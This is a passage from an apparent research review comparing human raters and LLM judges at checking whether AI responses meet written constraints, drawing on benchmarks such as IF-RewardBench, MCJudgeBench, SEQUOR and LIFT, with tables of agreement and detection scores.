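When workers rated everything in one task, their overall quality ratings followed how natural the sentence sounded and were unrelated to whether it included the facts. The pattern reversed when they rated each quality in a separate task. Workers seem to have checked prose instead of content in the combined task, but this depended on the scale. On two other scales, where workers compared each sentence with a reference sentence, overall quality correlated with informativeness at around 0.5 even in the combined task.

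Another reason for caution is that the workers barely agreed on two of the six-point ratings. In the combined task, agreement was 0.02 for overall quality and 0.07 for naturalness, so the link between those two ratings probably reflects individual habits more than anything in the sentences. But agreement was 0.93 for informativeness, where workers had a list of facts and judged whether the sentence contained them.

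The same researchers later reused part of this design in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which compared 21 systems. To keep the scores for quality and naturalness separate, they showed raters the facts only when the raters judged quality.

Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, argue that LLM developers are repeating the mistakes of machine translation. They warn that raters asked for a single preference put fluency ahead of factuality and consistency. They also cite *RankME* as evidence that people struggle to tell adequacy from fluency even when rating them on separate scales. Its figures support that only weakly, since ratings of naturalness and informativeness correlated at 0.15 at most. They better support the conclusion that what an overall score measures can depend on the other questions raters are asked.

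Fluency is now less useful for telling good answers from bad ones. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters found grammar or spelling errors in only about 1% of texts.

### When people are stricter than the judge

Human raters are sometimes at least as strict as an LLM judge. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of steering a model towards a topic, such as carrots, or away from toxic language. An LLM judge, the open model OLMo2-32B-IT, scored the texts from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether the topic appeared, and on whether the text followed a short instruction such as "Tell a story". To validate the judge, the researchers scored 1,200 texts themselves using the same guidelines, without knowing which method had produced each text.

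Chance-corrected agreement between the authors and the judge was 0.78 on topic and 0.62 on fluency, but only 0.46 on following the instruction. In 176 cases, the human rater gave the text a 1 (weakly related to the instruction) and the judge gave it a 2 (strongly related). These cases make up nearly half of all disagreements about instruction following.

One instruction was "Explain a belief". The model replied that a belief is a deep personal conviction, often based on experience or education. The human raters expected it to explain a particular belief, such as the belief that hard work pays off, rather than define the word. The judge accepted the definition because it was clearly on the subject. As with the cube problem in LLMBar, the reply stays close to the wording of the request but doesn't do what the user asked.

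"Explain a belief" is arguably vague, and a definition is arguably a fair reading of it. If we count all 176 cases as agreement, the share of texts on which the two sides match rises from 69% to 84%, almost the same as for fluency. So a large part of the gap comes from one recurring dispute about how to read short instructions. But the judge was also generous in general, giving 72% of texts across all the models and methods full marks for following the instruction.

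The human raters here were researchers with a written criterion, like the previous study's authors and unlike its hurried crowd workers. The result shows that attentive people can catch departures from the instructions that a mid-sized model accepts, but it doesn't show that people are stricter in general.

An LLM judge can also be stricter than human reviewers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), an LLM verifier was told to be strict about compliance. Human reviewers checked 10 outputs it had passed and 10 it had failed, and found no clear violation in any of the 20. Most of the verifier's objections concerned style or loosely specified requirements, such as conciseness. Twenty outputs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the reviewers counted only unambiguous violations. But the two studies together suggest that whether a model is more lenient than people depends heavily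 on its prompt and on how the model and the people each treat ambiguous instructions.

### Checking AI work against a written brief

In a direct test of human review, people would check AI-written text or code against a brief that it violates in known places. Some reviewers would get a checklist and some a time limit, and researchers would count the violations they caught and the false alarms they raised. It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment with current models. The human baseline on constraint lists in IF-RewardBench and the exhaustive transcript review at a food-ordering assistant, both discussed later, provide related evidence. Other recent studies resemble this test in some respects but don't report a human detection rate.

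*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions and had AI models review them. In one set, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as charging tax at a flat rate where the rules call for brackets. The AI reviewer could catch these bugs when the description inside the code stated the convention, because it could compare the code with the description. In a further test without any specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Five bugs per test are too few to establish a reliable rate, but a human reviewer who doesn't know the tax rule and has no brief also has nothing to check the code against.

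For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked outputs, for example by comparing them with other online sources. This comparison can reveal a false fact, but to find a missing section or a broken length limit, people would have to reread their own request.

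*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell. The fall may reflect workload as much as carelessness, since a reviewer who wrote the same number of comments while the code almost tripled would show a drop of about two thirds per line. Comments also fell on code with no detected AI use, and cleaner code would need fewer of them. Still, reviewers who give each line less attention are less likely to notice that the code departs from the original instructions.

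## One overall verdict against a list of constraints in IF-RewardBench

A reviewer rereading a long brief can easily overlook a requirement, so a list of the requirements should help. Wen and colleagues measured how much a list helps LLM judges. Their benchmark, IF-RewardBench, has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, and people labelled or checked every constraint in every response. Twelve judges gave a verdict on each constraint in a checklist, and they also compared whole responses without the checklist.

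### Ranking responses without weighing the constraints

Of the 842 instructions, 393 are single requests and 202 come at the end of a longer conversation. The other 247 include a system prompt, which is standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation and that take priority over the user's requests. Most instructions come from 14 existing benchmarks and from real use of chat services. An LLM drafted a checklist for each instruction that lacked one, and people corrected the lists, for example by deleting outdated requirements from earlier in a conversation. The average instruction has 5.4 constraints.

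In an example from Wen and colleagues, the user asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words with no more than ten different letters, plus a list of those letters. "I see three green trees in the street", followed by its eight letters, meets every constraint. "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" is long enough and comes with a correct list, but it uses 13 different letters. "She sees bees at the tree" uses only seven, but it is two words short and has no list. The first response is clearly the best. Ranking the other two requires deciding how much each constraint matters.

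Wen and colleagues avoid that decision by using Pareto dominance. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets, and at least one that the other breaks. Suppose an instruction has three constraints, with 1 for met and 0 for broken:

| Response | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

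A beats B because it meets every constraint that B meets, plus the second one. C can't be compared with either. It meets more constraints than B, but it breaks the first one, which B meets. The benchmark therefore includes only the pair A and B.

Two annotators then reviewed each ranked pair and removed it if either found it ambiguous, for instance because both responses broke the same constraint to different degrees. They kept 9,145 pairs (71.2%), or about 11 per instruction.

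The score for ranking is Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, it is the number of pairs the judge orders correctly minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. A judge that orders 8 of 10 pairs correctly and reverses 2 scores 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing averages 0, and reversing every pair scores −1.

When a judge works through a checklist, a response's score is the share of constraints the judge marks as met. If the judge overlooks the one violation that separates A from B, the two responses tie. Wen and colleagues use a variant called tau-b, which allows for ties. In its usual form, a judge that orders 6 of 10 pairs correctly and ties the other 4 gets a tau-b of 6/√(10 × 6), or about 0.77. If it had guessed on those 4 and got half right, it would get 0.6. A tie therefore lowers tau-b less than a guess does, which may slightly favour checklist scoring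 in the comparisons below.

### Violations that judges miss with the list in front of them

For per-constraint assessment, the judge receives the whole conversation, the response and the checklist. It must explain its verdict on each constraint, be as strict as possible, and keep the verdicts independent. The table compares the results with a human baseline, for which new annotators and inspectors followed the procedure that produced the original labels.

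| Reviewer | Violation F1 | F1 on met constraints | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.923 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 0.901 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.887 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.880 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.335 | 0.845 | 0.238 |

The violation column separates the judges much better than the met-constraint column, where they all score well. Because 74.6% of the constraints are met, a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 on met constraints, the same as Llama-3.3-70B.

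Wen and colleagues report F1 rather than violation recall, but recall can be roughly estimated from the two F1 scores and the share of met constraints. By this estimate, humans caught about 68% of the violations, Gemini-3-Pro 60%, GPT-5.1 54% and Llama-3.3-70B 25%, and all four had more missed violations than false alarms. These figures could be off by several points, because the published F1 scores are averages over instructions and the calculation treats them as totals. Still, they suggest that even a strong judge asked explicitly about each constraint missed roughly four violations in ten.

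The human score is not a clean ceiling, because the labels are themselves uncertain. At the first annotation, two people working independently agreed on 92% of verdicts, but their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.67. If both flagged violations at a similar rate, those numbers imply that each flagged about 14% of constraints and that they shared only about seven in ten of their flags. (The finished benchmark has a higher share of violations, probably in part because Wen and colleagues dropped responses that they could not rank.)

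An inspector resolved every disagreement and spot-checked about a third of the remaining responses. In a later round, annotators agreed with the final labels at a kappa of 0.87, but they could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so their agreement was not independent. Some of the apparent errors by both people and judges are probably defensible readings of a constraint. That makes the 0.06 gap in violation F1 between humans and Gemini-3-Pro hard to interpret, but it does not explain the 0.4 gap between humans and Llama-3.3-70B.

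Other work also finds LLM judges more lenient than people when the constraint is part of the question. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) examines long brainstorming conversations in which models drift away from the user's constraints. Of the 486 constraints that both people and an LLM judge assessed, people marked 12.6% as not satisfied and the judge marked 5.3%. When the judge did not consider a constraint satisfied, it could label it "stretched" or, more severely, "violated". Across the wider study, it chose "stretched" for 450 of 470 such constraints, whereas the human labels leaned towards "violated".

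Training may reduce such misses. *IF-CRITIC* (2026), whose team overlaps with IF-RewardBench's, describes a model trained to assess each constraint on a checklist. Its developers report that it beats Gemini-3-Pro as a judge, though they ran the evaluation themselves.

### The same judges without the list

For overall assessment, the judge sees two responses and decides which follows the instructions better. The prompt tells it to prioritise instruction following and ignore length, which makes the question more specific than LLMBar's vague plain prompt. After the judge has compared every pair, Wen and colleagues turn its choices into a ranking with Elo scores, a rating method from chess.

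Each cell below gives Kendall's tau with the checklist first and without it second.

| Judge | Single request | Longer conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 | 0.572 / 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 | 0.519 / 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 | 0.422 / 0.270 |
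| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 | 0.395 / 0.288 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.202 / 0.098 | 0.214 / 0.127 | 0.296 / −0.062 | 0.238 / 0.054 |

All twelve judges tested both with and without the list of constraints had a higher average with it. Without the list, Llama-3.3-70B was close to guessing. Its tau of 0.054 corresponds to ordering about 53% of pairs correctly if there are no ties.

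The list improved the averages, but on single requests it made no difference to GPT-5-mini, and Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without it. These three judges gained only when the constraints were spread over a conversation or a system prompt. This fits Wen and colleagues' suggestion that judges struggle to identify the constraints in complex instructions. When everything the user wants is in one message, a strong judge can apparently find the constraints itself. In a longer exchange, a judge without the list also has to work out which earlier requirements still apply.

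The comparison can't isolate the effect of the list, because the judge's task changes too. With the checklist, the judge assesses one response at a time and explains every verdict, whereas without it the judge gives a short explanation and names a winner. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) separates the two changes in a study of facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. Giving a judge the list of facts while still asking for one open-ended score closed about a third of the gap to a system that gave a definite verdict on each fact. The remaining two thirds came from the separate verdicts. Clinical notes may not be representative, but the result is a reason not to rely on pasting a checklist into a prompt that still asks for one score.

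*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on three general benchmarks for judges. Adding evaluation criteria and other guidance to the prompt of the open model Qwen3.5-27B lowered its average score from 83.9 to 81.0. When the model instead followed a procedure of selecting the relevant criteria and recording evidence for each before deciding, its average rose to 86.2.

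Chen and colleagues also ran IF-RewardBench's overall assessment. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.411 when it only compared responses and 0.524 when it followed a version of the procedure designed for instruction following. The higher score is just above Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513, but Gemini-3-Flash still scored higher on system prompts (0.489 against 0.413). The researchers were testing their own method, so independent replication would be useful.

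The plain score of 0.411 is well above the 0.129 that Qwen-3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, scored on the same task. Judges are improving quickly at this, so the scores in Wen and colleagues' tables probably understate what the best current models can do.

### When the system prompt contradicts the user

Fifty of the 247 instructions with system prompts come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the developer's rules often conflict with the user's request. In one case, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The response that obeys the system prompt is labelled as better. Gemini-3-Flash chose that response, while GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 chose the one that followed the user's request.

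Without the checklist, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 on these instructions and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, so both reversed far more pairs than they ordered correctly. Even Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini scored only 0.161 and 0.211. In the published examples, the judges' explanations describe the conflict accurately and then resolve it in the user's favour, so the negative scores don't mean that the judges failed to read the constraints.

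The judging prompt doesn't say that the system prompt takes priority. The checklists in these examples contain only the system prompt's requirements, so a judge using them doesn't have to decide which instructions take priority. A good part of the gap on system prompts therefore comes from the judging prompt's lack of a priority rule. If each instruction counts equally, leaving out these 50 would raise GLM-4.6's score without the checklist from 0.189 to about 0.38, close to the 0.409 it gets with the checklist on the full set. Adding a sentence about priority to the prompt might close much of the gap, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

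### Why polish is not enough to explain the errors

LLMBar's wrong answers often came from a stronger writer than the right ones. In IF-RewardBench, the same model wrote every response to a given instruction, which limits differences in style and writing quality. Annotators also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style, or in which the response that followed instructions less well was better written. The better and worse responses are similar in length, averaging 1,276 and 1,248 characters, and the better one is longer in 49% of pairs.

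So when a judge ranks the wrong response higher, the reason is usually not that the response reads better. The design can't rule out a subtler effect of polish on the verdicts for individual constraints. If all the responses are fluent, a judge could be too lenient with all of them, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Reward models did worst under these conditions. The best of the eight, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached a tau of 0.133, and six scored below 0.1. The same model did well on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where it could usually succeed by picking the answer that addressed the right task. In IF-RewardBench, both responses attempt the same task in a similar style and may differ by only one forbidden word.

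Skywork's Qwen3-8B version, a related model, shows the same weakness on RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that it scored 0.96 on the subset for on-topic answers of good quality and 0.94 on safety, but 0.49 on the subset for precise instructions. In training, such a model would probably reward a chatbot for staying on topic much more reliably than for obeying a word limit.

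### Which constraints are hard, and what more computing buys

Judges did best on numerical constraints, such as a 15-line poem, and on format constraints, such as an answer in JSON. They had the most trouble with style and with what Wen and colleagues call situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. They also fell furthest behind humans on these two. Wen and colleagues suggest that a plain yes or no may not suit such constraints, since a response can be partly in character. Judges also struggled more with conditional instructions, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and otherwise in Chinese, and with tasks that have several ordered steps.

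The judges' rankings also got worse when instructions had more constraints, when conversations had four or more turns, and when a stronger model had written the responses. Better models' responses tend to differ less from one another, which makes them harder to rank. As chatbots improve, judges may need to improve too, just to stay as reliable as they are now.

Reasoning at length before the verdict helped both GLM-4.6 and Qwen-3-32B and, at least for GLM-4.6, it helped far more with the checklist. Wen and colleagues tested this by switching the reasoning mode off. With the checklist, GLM-4.6's tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284 and Qwen-3-32B's from 0.285 to 0.253. Without the checklist, each fell by only about 0.02.

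The benefit of the reasoning mode may not extend to judging quality in general. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests Qwen3-32B as a judge of long documents. The model's average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.520 without the reasoning mode and 0.365 with it. A rubric raised these to 0.565 and 0.451.

Wen and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the same judge answers several times and the most common verdict counts. With the checklist, five votes raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484. Without it, seven votes raised the score from 0.270 to 0.304. Qwen-3-32B barely improved with the checklist, from 0.285 to 0.298 at best. Nine votes were never better than seven. Voting can correct a judge's occasional mistakes, but it can't catch a violation that the judge misses nearly every time. GLM-4.6 with five votes still ranked responses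 less accurately than GPT-5-mini did with one.

### Choosing the best of eight

Developers often use a judge to select one response from several, so Wen and colleagues tested judges on this task with 300 new instructions from a chat service. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses, and people labelled whether each response met each constraint. Each judge chose a response, and the judge's score was the share of constraints that response met. If several responses tied for first place, the score was the average of their shares.

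| Judge | Selected with checklist | Selected without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.838 | 0.857 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.817 |

The checklist's advantage disappears here. Eight of the twelve judges selected better responses without it, although the differences are at most two percentage points. Ties are a likely reason, since a judge that overlooks violations may give several responses full marks and be unable to choose between them, whereas direct comparison usually produces a winner. Requests from ordinary chat users may also have constraints that are easier to find than those in the benchmark.

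Wen and colleagues report that scores on IF-RewardBench predict success at this selection task better than scores on LLMBar and two other benchmarks do. For example, Skywork's reward model and DeepSeek-V3.2 tie on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores higher on IF-RewardBench and also selects better responses. However, the overall correlation is based on only 15 judges, whose selection scores all lie between 0.80 and 0.86.

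Direct comparison also takes more evaluations than a checklist, since ranking eight responses requires 28 comparisons but only eight checklist assessments. It can only establish which response is best, so a developer deciding whether to send that response still needs to know whether it meets the constraints. Even the responses that GPT-5-mini selected without a list, the best set in the test, broke about one constraint in seven.

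## High accuracy with missed violations in MCJudgeBench

The answers in MCJudgeBench fail about one constraint in seven, so a judge that approved every constraint would be right 85% of the time. Most of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested were right less often than that.

Lee and colleagues took 141 instructions with 653 constraints from two older collections, InFoBench and ComplexBench. The instructions average 39 words in the easiest group and 228 in the most complex. The researchers chose Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to write one answer to each instruction, because stronger models tend to meet nearly every constraint and leave judges few violations to find. Human annotators then labelled each constraint "yes" if the answer clearly met it (555 constraints), "partial" if the answer met it only in part (33), or "no" if the answer broke it or left it out (65).

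The judges must give every constraint on the list one of the same three labels, so any violation they miss is one they were asked about directly.

### The score for approving everything

A judge that always answers "yes" gets 555 of 653 verdicts right, or 85.0%. It wrongly passes the other 98 constraints, so its F1 on "yes" is 2 × 555 / (2 × 555 + 98), or about 0.92. Its F1 on "partial" and "no" is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.92 / 3, or about 0.31.

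| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 85.0% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 85.8% | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 85.5% | 0.518 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 85.3% | 0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 84.8% | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 83.6% | 0.569 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 82.8% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 80.9% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 77.0% | 0.441 |

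Lee and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting, and only three exceeded 85.0% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, got five more verdicts right than a judge that approves everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning got 14 fewer right, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 27 fewer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-4B also score above 85.0%, but their macro-F1 scores are low, so they probably reached that figure mainly by answering "yes" often. Lee and colleagues add that Qwen3.5-4B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, and judges may favour text that resembles their own.

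Every judge's macro-F1 is well above 0.31, so all of them detect some violations. Their accuracy is no better than the baseline's because they also raise false alarms and confuse "partial" with "no".

### Why the less accurate judge can be more useful

As with the two judges that Collot and colleagues compared, the choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A developer who has a person check every flag would probably accept extra false alarms to catch more violations, since a false alarm takes a minute or two to check and a missed violation reaches the user. A developer whose system automatically rewrites every flagged answer might not accept the extra false alarms.

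The published scores show that Sonnet did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the two violation labels, "partial" and "no", despite its lower accuracy. Sonnet gave 112 wrong verdicts and Gemini gave 93. Even if every one of those errors involved a "yes", F1 on "yes" would be at least 0.89 for Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini. Given their macro-F1 scores, their average F1 on the violation labels can then be at most 0.51 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Gemini. Because F1 on "yes" can't exceed 1, Sonnet's average must also be at least 0.45, which is above Gemini's maximum. Still, an average F1 of about 0.5 is poor for the best judge in the test.

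Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite allows a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning setting changes. Turning reasoning on lowered its accuracy from 85.5% to 83.6% but raised its macro-F1 from 0.518 to 0.569, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have switched reasoning off. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it.

### Partly met constraints

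In Lee and colleagues' plot of F1 by label, the judges score high on "yes", lower on "no" and by far the lowest on "partial". Most judges label a partly met constraint "yes" more often than "partial". For example, a judge may well pass an answer that gives most, but not all, of the pieces of information an instruction asks for.

The judging prompt may contribute to this, because it tells judges to use "partial" only when there is clear evidence that the answer only partly meets the constraint, which could discourage them from using the label. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, by contrast, the judge used its middle label for nearly everything it objected to. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that people find borderline cases hard to label.

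Three-way scoring can also make a judge look worse than it is. A judge that labels a partly met constraint "no" has detected the problem, but the label still counts as an error and lowers F1 on both labels. If a developer only needs to know whether to send the answer, the harmful error is labeling that constraint "yes".

### How much 98 violations can show

The 33 "partial" constraints determine a third of the macro-F1. If a judge labels half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error on that accuracy is about ±17 percentage points. For the 65 "no" constraints, the margin at the same accuracy is about ±12 points. These margins assume that the violations are independent, which they often aren't.

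One instruction was to give an age rating for a violent video game, then an explanation of at most 50 characters with no emotional attitude. The model's entire answer was "R-rated". The annotators gave three "no" labels, for the missing explanation, its length and its tone. That follows their rule that an omission counts as "no", but it means a single omission accounts for three of the benchmark's 65 clear violations. A judge could also reasonably mark the length limit as met, because a missing explanation doesn't exceed 50 characters.

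The violations are also unevenly spread. Only 11 are in the easiest group, where a judge that approved everything would score 91.6%, while 44 are in the most complex group, where it would score 76.3%. So the benchmark can support the broad finding that judges with high accuracy can still be weak at detecting violations, but small differences between judges, or between types of constraint, may be noise. *RubricEval* (2026), a similar benchmark that tests judges on individual criteria, has 3,486 items and should allow finer comparisons.

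### Verdicts that change when nothing relevant has changed

Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges give consistent verdicts. In the first test, each judge assessed the same answers five times at a temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness to a model's output. For the other two tests, they set the temperature to zero to minimise randomness. In the second, they reordered the constraint list, formatted it differently or moved sections of the prompt. In the third, they used 201 rewritten answers with small changes of wording or order. People had checked that none of these rewrites changed a label.

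The table gives the percentage of constraints on which the verdict changed.

| Judge | Five identical runs | Changed prompt | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
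| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The figures for identical runs look high partly because one different verdict among five counts as a change, while the other tests compare two verdicts at a time. Lee and colleagues also report how often the verdicts differ when the five runs are compared in pairs, and those rates are about half as high (2.5% for Sonnet with reasoning, 18.1% for Llama). By that measure, rewriting the answer changed more verdicts than asking again in six of the nine tests of commercial models, even though the repeated runs had added randomness.

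When a new prompt or a rewritten answer changed whether a judge's verdict was correct, changes from right to wrong were usually about as common as changes from wrong to right. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was one of the exceptions, with 64% of its changes under new prompts going from right to wrong. When the changes balance, accuracy can stay almost the same even though the judge catches different violations each time.

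Stability is also a poor guide to which judge catches more violations. Without reasoning, Haiku was the most stable judge across identical runs. Reasoning made it much less stable but raised its macro-F1 slightly, from 0.585 to 0.603. Sonnet was the only model that became both more stable and better with reasoning.

Smaller models can give replies that the researchers' software can't read. Counting these replies as changes raises Llama's figure for new prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%.

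Even a steady verdict can rest on unsteady reasons. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models write performance reviews and career statements from invented employee data. The same models then judged all 320 texts against yes-or-no checklists, with 90 runs for each text at a temperature of zero. On average, over 99% of the repeated verdicts agreed. (The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, fell to 88.6% on a constraint that combined two requirements.)

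The judges also had to justify each verdict, and some justifications varied a great deal between runs. For word limits, Shergadwala extracted the judge's word count from each run. The most common count appeared in an average of 19% of runs for the performance reviews and 30% for the career statements. The judge might count 185 words in a review in one run and 192 in another, and pass it both times because the limit was 200.

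This strongly suggests that the judges were estimating rather than counting, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong, because Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with correct labels. A bad estimate still gives the right verdict for a text far below the limit. Varying reasons can also be harmless. When judges were asked whether a career statement felt action-oriented, the most common justification appeared in only 35% of runs, partly because they cited different words, such as "transform" and "lead", which could both be good evidence.

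Shergadwala recommends using code for anything it can verify, such as word limits and exact phrases, and keeping LLM judges for questions such as tone.

### When violations were the easy part

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found almost the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. SEQUOR tests whether chatbots keep following constraints over 50-turn conversations. Before relying on LLM judges to score those conversations, the researchers tested four judges on 500 task-constraint pairs. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to meet the constraint and one meant to break it. The judges then said whether each answer satisfied the constraint.

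| Judge | Violations identified | Compliant answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 98.1% | 84.9% |

Violation recall is therefore over 98% for every judge, and false alarms are the larger problem. Half of these answers break their constraint. If only 15% did, as in MCJudgeBench, GLM-4.7 would catch about 148 of 150 violations in 1,000 constraints but also raise about 76 false alarms, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

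The deliberate violations probably explain much of the high recall. One constraint in the collection requires all responses to be snarky. A model that sets out to break it can write an ordinary, polite answer, which is easy for the judge to catch. Violations in real work often come from a model that tried to comply and narrowly failed, for example by writing two sentences that avoid most, but not all, words with an "e".

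The choice of constraints also favoured the judges. Canaverde and colleagues kept only constraints on which three LLM judges agreed for at least 70% of tasks, to remove subjective ones such as "Write a creative response". To remove constraints that models meet by default, such as "Answer in proper English", they had models answer tasks without seeing the constraint, and kept it only if each of the three judges judged that at least 70% of those answers broke it. This second filter would exclude any constraint on which one of these judges tends to be lenient. All three were then among the four judges tested.

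The judges' task was also simpler, because they saw one answer and one constraint at a time and could only say yes or no. The judges in MCJudgeBench had to judge an average of 4.6 constraints, choosing from three possible labels.

Nobody seems to have run the same judges on both kinds of violation, but two closely related models can be roughly compared. GLM-4.6 had a violation F1 of 0.531 on IF-RewardBench, where a quarter of the constraints are violated. With the error rates it showed in SEQUOR, GLM-4.7 would have a violation F1 of about 0.88 on a test with the same share of violations. Improvement from one version to the next is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so most of it presumably comes from differences between the tests.

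The false alarms concern answers that were meant to comply, so deliberate violations don't explain them. Some of these answers may actually break the constraint, because models sometimes fail to follow one, and Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset of the answers by hand. If GPT-5.2 was asked to avoid pronouns but used one, a judge that flagged it would be marked wrong. Models are much less likely to fail when asked to break a constraint, so label errors of this kind would mostly make judges look too strict.

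Judges also differ in whether they more often miss violations or flag compliant answers. *UDHRBench* (2026) had four models judge whether answers were consistent with human rights, a different task from checking a user's constraints, and compared all four with the same human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they flagged compliant answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse under every prompt tested. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 with one basic prompt and 20 to 1 with another, but by only about 5 to 1 when the prompt included worked examples.

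## How much text the judge is shown in the LIFT experiment

SEQUOR's judges saw one constraint at a time and caught nearly every violation. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) also asked judges about one constraint at a time, but varied how much text the judges saw. Judges shown a whole document passed almost everything.

The judge study supports LIFT-Bench, a benchmark from AI21 Labs in which models draft documents from an outline. Most of its constraints apply to a single section. In a task about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must trace the event's origins, discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Code checks the language and the word count, and an LLM judge checks the content.

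### The same constraint with a document or a passage

Goldstein and colleagues sampled 305 pairs of a constraint and a response, using only the constraints that need a judge, which concern content, tables, lists and code snippets. Human annotators decided that the response met the constraint in 227 pairs and broke it in 78.

In one setting, the judge received the user's original request with all its constraints, the complete document, and a question about one constraint. Many pipelines use an LLM judge this way. In the other setting, it received only the constraint, the passage the constraint governs, and a short reconstructed request naming the topic and the section.

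When shown the whole document, Qwen2.5-32B passed 279 of the 305 pairs and flagged 26, while Gemma-4-31B passed 292 and flagged 13. Even if every flag had been correct, Qwen would have caught only 26 of the 78 violations (33%) and Gemma only 13 (17%), and the actual counts were lower.

| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught (of 78) | False alarms (of 227) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
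| Approves everything | – | 0 | 0 | 74.4% | 0.427 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 | 22 | 68.5% | 0.444 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 10 | 3 | 76.7% | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Passage | 49 | 96 | 59.0% | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | Passage | 28 | 39 | 70.8% | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-32B | Passage | 48 | 72 | 66.6% | 0.619 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Passage | 33 | 6 | 83.3% | 0.730 |

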